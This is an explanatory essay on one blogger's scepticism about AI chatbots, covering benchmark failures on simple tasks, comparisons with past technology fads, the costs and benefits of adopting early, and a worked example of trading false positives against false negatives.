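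These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers used only original questions that at least one of five models failed in four attempts. The comparison between models is more useful, and suggests that someone using a cheap default model and someone using the best one can get very different results from the same simple question, as Eden's friends did. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text and symbols. That fits Eden's tests fairly well, since longer thinking stopped Gemini from inventing TLDs but might not have corrected the misreading of a newspaper.

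SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them trick questions, shows how quickly such gaps can close. Its makers built it to show that people with no special training still beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The site has now crossed out its claim that this score beats every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, and the words "Still Surpasses" in its headline.

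In 2025 Eden asked why he should trust a chatbot with anything more complicated if it couldn't compare two lists. A year later he wrote that his question was hardly on the level of solving Navier-Stokes, a set of equations that describe how fluids flow. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier-Stokes problem, and then describe models that cannot reliably count mugs. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he calls probably the world's stupidest benchmark. The two models he credits with making coding agents dependable in November 2025 both drew terrible bicycles, and one drew a pelican that looked like a duck.

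The Google results suggest that a user who doesn't know the answer has an easy way to catch some errors, which is to ask again in a new conversation and see whether the answers disagree. The top five models all succeeded at least once within four tries on every group of questions, so many of their errors appear in some tries but not others. Asking again won't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, and for two lists of names it is still quicker to have the chatbot write the comparison as code and run it on the official lists.

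## Earlier fads and the case against hurried adoption

Readers told Eden in 2025 that AI would be better in a year, and they turned out partly right on his question about two lists. He had heard similar promises about many other products. In *This time is different*, a short post from February 2026, he names twenty. They include blockchain, NFTs, cartoon avatars, the metaverse, augmented reality, smart glasses, 3D televisions and curved televisions. He also lists hoverboards, jetpacks, quantum computing, small nuclear reactors and Beanie Babies. The other seven are AMP, Frogans, iBeacons, the Physical Web, Quibi, Stadia and WiMAX.

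Those seven have faded or were always obscure. AMP is a Google format for fast mobile web pages, and Frogans were meant as an alternative to web pages. iBeacons are small radio transmitters that trigger messages on nearby phones, and the Physical Web was a similar Google project. Quibi streamed short shows to phones, Stadia streamed video games, and WiMAX is a wireless broadband standard.

Eden complains that the "dudes" who promoted earlier fads now won't stop talking about AI. When he points out how their earlier enthusiasms ended, they answer that this time is different. He quotes the investor Sir John Templeton, who counted those words among "the four most costly words in the annals of investing". Eden doesn't doubt that AI will be part of the future, but thinks it will obviously be just one technology among many. He illustrates this with Terry Pratchett's fictional city of Ankh-Morpork,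 which welcomes barbarian invaders and their money. Within a couple of months, the invaders have become another minority group with its own food shops.

Eden's list is weak evidence about AI because he picked only disappointments. Successes such as the internet and the smartphone had excitable promoters too. To find out how often hype comes true, someone would have to list everything the technology press was excited about in, say, 2007 and count how much of it people still use. The twenty items also have little in common. Beanie Babies were stuffed toys that people hoarded as investments, while engineers are still developing quantum computers and small reactors, and nobody knows yet how those will turn out. Eden says everything on the list except Quibi survives in some form, though Google closed Stadia in 2023.

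Eden doesn't name any promoters, so readers can't check whether the people who pushed curved televisions are now pushing AI. If the same people call every new product the future, their praise doesn't help readers tell good products from bad ones. That is a reason to ignore the praise and look at the product, but not a reason to expect the product to fail. Templeton's warning doesn't show that AI will fail either, because it applies only when the new situation is "virtually a repeat" of an old one, and Eden and the promoters disagree about whether AI is a repeat.

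### What a bubble leaves behind

A reader of the post replied that there are three kinds of bubble. A soap bubble leaves almost nothing when it pops. A rubber balloon leaves some residue in one or two places, and the reader thought smart glasses might end up that way. The third kind splatters everything. The internet was about as niche as CB radio until the late 1990s, then went through a boom and a bust, and afterwards was everywhere. Someone who bought internet shares in 1999 could be right about the internet and still lose their savings. The reader expected AI to go the same way as the internet, but warned that this did not make it a safe investment.

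Another reader wondered whether the money going into AI hardware made this bubble more robust. Eden answered by citing "dark fibre", the fibre-optic cable that companies laid during the dot-com boom and left unused after the crash. Other companies eventually used it, but Eden doubted that anyone would want worn-out storage drives and burnt-out chips. He has a point about the chips, but buildings and power connections last longer, and a trained model is a file, which doesn't wear out.

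AI has far more users than most things on Eden's list ever had. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. CTV News reported that the company passed one billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT, later than it had hoped. Most of these people pay nothing; when OpenAI had a little over 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one in eighteen. But people who find a free chatbot useless can stop using it, and the number of users has kept rising.

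So AI is very unlikely to be a soap bubble. One of Eden's readers described something closer to the balloon, saying that LLMs will always be useful for turning free text in any language into machine-readable data, but that nearly all the rest of the hype was unfounded. That was too narrow even in February 2026, when many programmers were using coding agents every day. Eden's own conclusion, that AI is one technology among many, is safer, mainly because it commits him to so little that it would also be true of electricity.

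### Being left behind

In March 2026, Eden's post *I'm OK being left behind, thanks!* disputed a favourite argument of technology promoters, that people who don't adopt early will be left behind. Years earlier, someone had tried to get him into cryptocurrency. Eden said he would rather wait until it was more useful, less volatile, easier to use and utterly reliable, and the person asked whether he wanted to get left behind. Eden found this bizarre, and asked what the point of getting in early was if Bitcoin was going to free everyone from economic drudgery.

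The post set off an argument of more than 400 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and frontpage carries a copy. Commenters quoted Eden's account of how he came to use Git, which most developers now use to track changes to their code. He ignored it when it was new and picked it up once it was stable and jobs began to require it. He has tried several AI tools and found some good, most bad, and few useful to him at present. If the technology is as amazing as its fans say, he expects to become productive with it on "a timescale of my choosing not yours".

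The first commenter asked which jobs don't require AI tools by now. It's a good question, because by the rule Eden applied to Git, many programmers may be unable to wait any longer. Others answered that the move to Git had taken years. One had moved a major project to Git only the year before, and some of his colleagues had never used it at work.

Bitcoin is an awkward example for Eden because some early buyers made a fortune. One commenter who had sold all his cryptocurrency said he was happier for it, but complained of "crypto kiddies" driving past him in Lamborghinis. Other commenters thought the early buyers had been lucky, and knew many more people who had lost money. Another pointed out in Eden's favour that if Bitcoin really were the future of money, people could buy it later at a stable price and lose nothing by waiting. People profit from an investment by buying before the price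 rises, but someone who adopts a useful tool late loses only the use of it in the meantime.

That loss can be large. A programmer on Hacker News said LLMs had dramatically shortened the distance between an idea and a working program, and another argued that people who learn a skill early have more of their working lives left to use it. A third used AI every day but thought he could stop for a year and pick it up again, probably more easily, because the tools would be better. He suspected early adopters might even do worse if they got used to ways of working that soon went out of date.

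Someone else asked why Eden didn't evaluate new things instead of ignoring them until it was too late. But Eden does evaluate them. He told the forum that he had written his master's dissertation on whether the metaverse lived up to its hype, and had found that it didn't. He has also asked chatbots the same question in three different years. For him, waiting means trying a product now and then without reorganising his work around it, which takes him very little effort.

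Dan Q, a software engineer and blogger, published a reply to Eden on 20 March about being happy to "wait and see" instead of buying into every fad. In April he wondered how junior developers would gain experience if everyone encouraged them to use LLMs instead of trying and failing for themselves. A beginner who relies on AI from the start may get ahead of colleagues for a while but never learn to spot its mistakes.

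### What it costs to wait

The price of AI is falling fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It cites another of about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but about 3-fold on a harder set. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs £1,300 today would cost £100 in a year and less than £8 the year after.

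Falling prices are a good reason to delay a job that a buyer pays for once and doesn't need soon, such as transcribing an archive of old newspapers. They matter much less for a monthly subscription, because people who subscribe now will also benefit from next year's improvements. Subscribers only have to decide whether this month's use is worth the price. So falling prices are mainly an argument against long contracts and expensive custom systems.

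Waiting also makes it easier to avoid depending on a supplier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that AI companies are using low prices to lure customers. If so, models that run at home limit how far the companies can raise prices later, because no one can raise the price of a model the user has already downloaded.

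Skills seem to lose value quickly too. *Funhouse mirror* (2026), by a programmer who uses AI agents all day, reports that tricks from six months ago are often obsolete. Many of the tricks helped models work out what the user wanted, and models have got better at doing that unaided, so latecomers have far less to learn. This is one person's experience, but that person has every reason to value their own expertise. Anthropic's finding that experienced users succeed more often is weak evidence against this. Part of what those users learn may be when an LLM is worth using at all. That judgement probably lasts longer than a prompting trick, but it needs updating as well, since anyone who gave up on chatbots after Eden's test in 2025 would have been wrong about the best ones a year later.

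There is less evidence about companies. Exponent (2026), a consultancy, cites a 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence report that organisations scrap 46% of their AI projects between the proof of concept and broad adoption. Exponent adds that some companies report savings of tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in call centres and sales. A proof of concept is meant to show cheaply whether something works, so the 46% is not necessarily a warning against haste, and Eden would presumably approve of dropping the projects that fail. Neither figure compares firms that started early with similar firms that waited, which is the comparison a manager would want.

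Waiting is also easier for Eden than for many of his readers. He has a long career behind him, while someone looking for a first job has little choice if employers ask for AI skills. One commenter called waiting the "lazy guy path" and said that people who don't adapt lose their jobs. Another replied that most people who lose their jobs could have done nothing to prevent it. A programmer claimed that AI let people do five times their normal work, and someone answered that his pay would stay the same while his colleagues got fired. If that is right, a worker who learns early may keep the job but get little of the benefit.

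### Starting with the user's problem

Eden's advice on when to adopt AI is older than these two posts. In October 2023 he published *AI isn't a drill, and your users don't want holes*. The title plays on the saying that people want a hole, not a drill. Eden thought the saying didn't go far enough, so he kept asking why. People want the hole for a picture hook, the hook for a picture, the picture for a pleasant home and the home, he suggests, to attract a mate.

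He had learned this by trying to sell websites. The restaurants near his home had dreadful ones, with broken links and bad pictures, and he thought the owners would pay him for something better. But they didn't need better websites, because they already had the customers they wanted. Most nights the restaurants filled up with walk-ins, most other customers were happy to phone, and takeaway orders came through delivery apps.

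Eden saw a post by someone who wanted to sell AI to local businesses and asked what the product should be. The suggestions included a branded ChatGPT and automated customer support. Eden replied with the examples of two businesses he deals with. His plumber has more work than he can handle and is good at picking the lucrative jobs, so he doesn't need an AI trained on five years of data to tell him which customers to put first. The local charity shop needs more volunteers to sort donations, not a chatbot that makes up what is on its shelves. A chatbot could describe the stock correctly only if somebody listed every donation first, which would give the volunteers even more work.

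Eden says that sellers should talk to people and find out what they struggle with, but he doesn't report asking the plumber or the shop. A plumber with too much work might welcome help with invoices or with calls he misses during a job. Eden's conclusion that AI is "a tool, not a product" is also too simple. A drill is both, and OpenAI has sold tens of millions of subscriptions to a general tool without knowing what each buyer wants it for, since buyers can work out their own uses. His advice to talk to people first suits someone who offers a business a finished AI service without knowing what problems the business has.

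One of his readers worked for a company like that. It sold services but underfunded the documentation its customers depended on. Then it hired a product manager who discovered that ChatGPT could answer questions from uploaded PDFs, and this became the official plan for documentation. But nobody had written good documents, and a chatbot that reads bad ones doesn't solve that problem.

Eden asks the same question about other technologies, as in his post "What is the user need for cryptocurrency?", which appears on his blog alongside *The complexity is the attraction*. The question fits his time at the Government Digital Service, whose first design principle is to start with user needs.

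### Deciding which mistakes to accept

If AI does suit the problem, the buyer still has to decide what failure rate to accept, a question Eden put to senior leaders. A hypothetical example shows why this is hard. A clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. Its test catches 90% of the ill people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones.

| | Test says ill | Test says healthy |
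|---|---|---|
| 100 people who are ill | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 people who are healthy | 495 | 9,405 |

The test tells 495 healthy people that they are ill (false positives) and 10 ill people that they are healthy (false negatives). Only about 15% of the 585 people who test positive are ill, because the clinic tests so many more healthy people than ill ones. A company selling the test could truthfully say that it is right for 95% of people, but a doctor who told everyone they were healthy, without examining them, would be right for 99%.

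If the clinic makes the test stricter, so that it catches 70% of the ill and wrongly flags only 1% of the healthy, false alarms drop from 495 to 99, but missed cases rise from 10 to 30. The clinic would spare 396 healthy people a fright and miss 20 more ill ones. That is worth doing only if a missed case is less than about twenty times as bad as a false alarm. For a serious disease that doctors can treat, a missed case is probably worse than that. Criminal courts tend to treat the false alarm as the worse error. Eden cites Blackstone's ratio, the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

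One of Eden's readers suggested using two checks in a row, but this also involves a trade-off. If a doctor re-examines the 585 people and correctly judges nine in ten of both the ill and the healthy, the false alarms fall to about 50 but the missed cases rise from 10 to 19. A better test can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Digital Journal describes a breast-screening trial in which AI helped doctors find more cancers with no increase in false positives.

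Often nobody outside the company has the numbers to fill in such a table. Users of a social network notice the abusive posts that stay up and the harmless ones that disappear, but Eden points out that they can't tell how many posts the moderators judged correctly. One reader knew people who permanently lost accounts with 10,000 followers each because moderators mistook sarcasm or a play fight for abuse. An overall failure rate can also hide who suffers from the failures. Eden notes that many abuse detectors fail because developers trained them on biased data.

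The acceptable error rate also depends on who would otherwise do the job. On Hacker News, a programmer compared people who refuse AI to an accountant who sticks to pen and paper. Someone replied that they would hire the accountant with the pen if the calculator gave plausible wrong answers 20% of the time. The programmer asked how often that accountant made mistakes, and listed ways to catch the AI's errors, including automated tests and releasing new software in phases. Another commenter asked how a phased release could improve an LLM's error rate. It can't, but it reduces the number of people who encounter a mistake before somebody fixes it, so a buyer should count both the errors the model makes and those that reach users.
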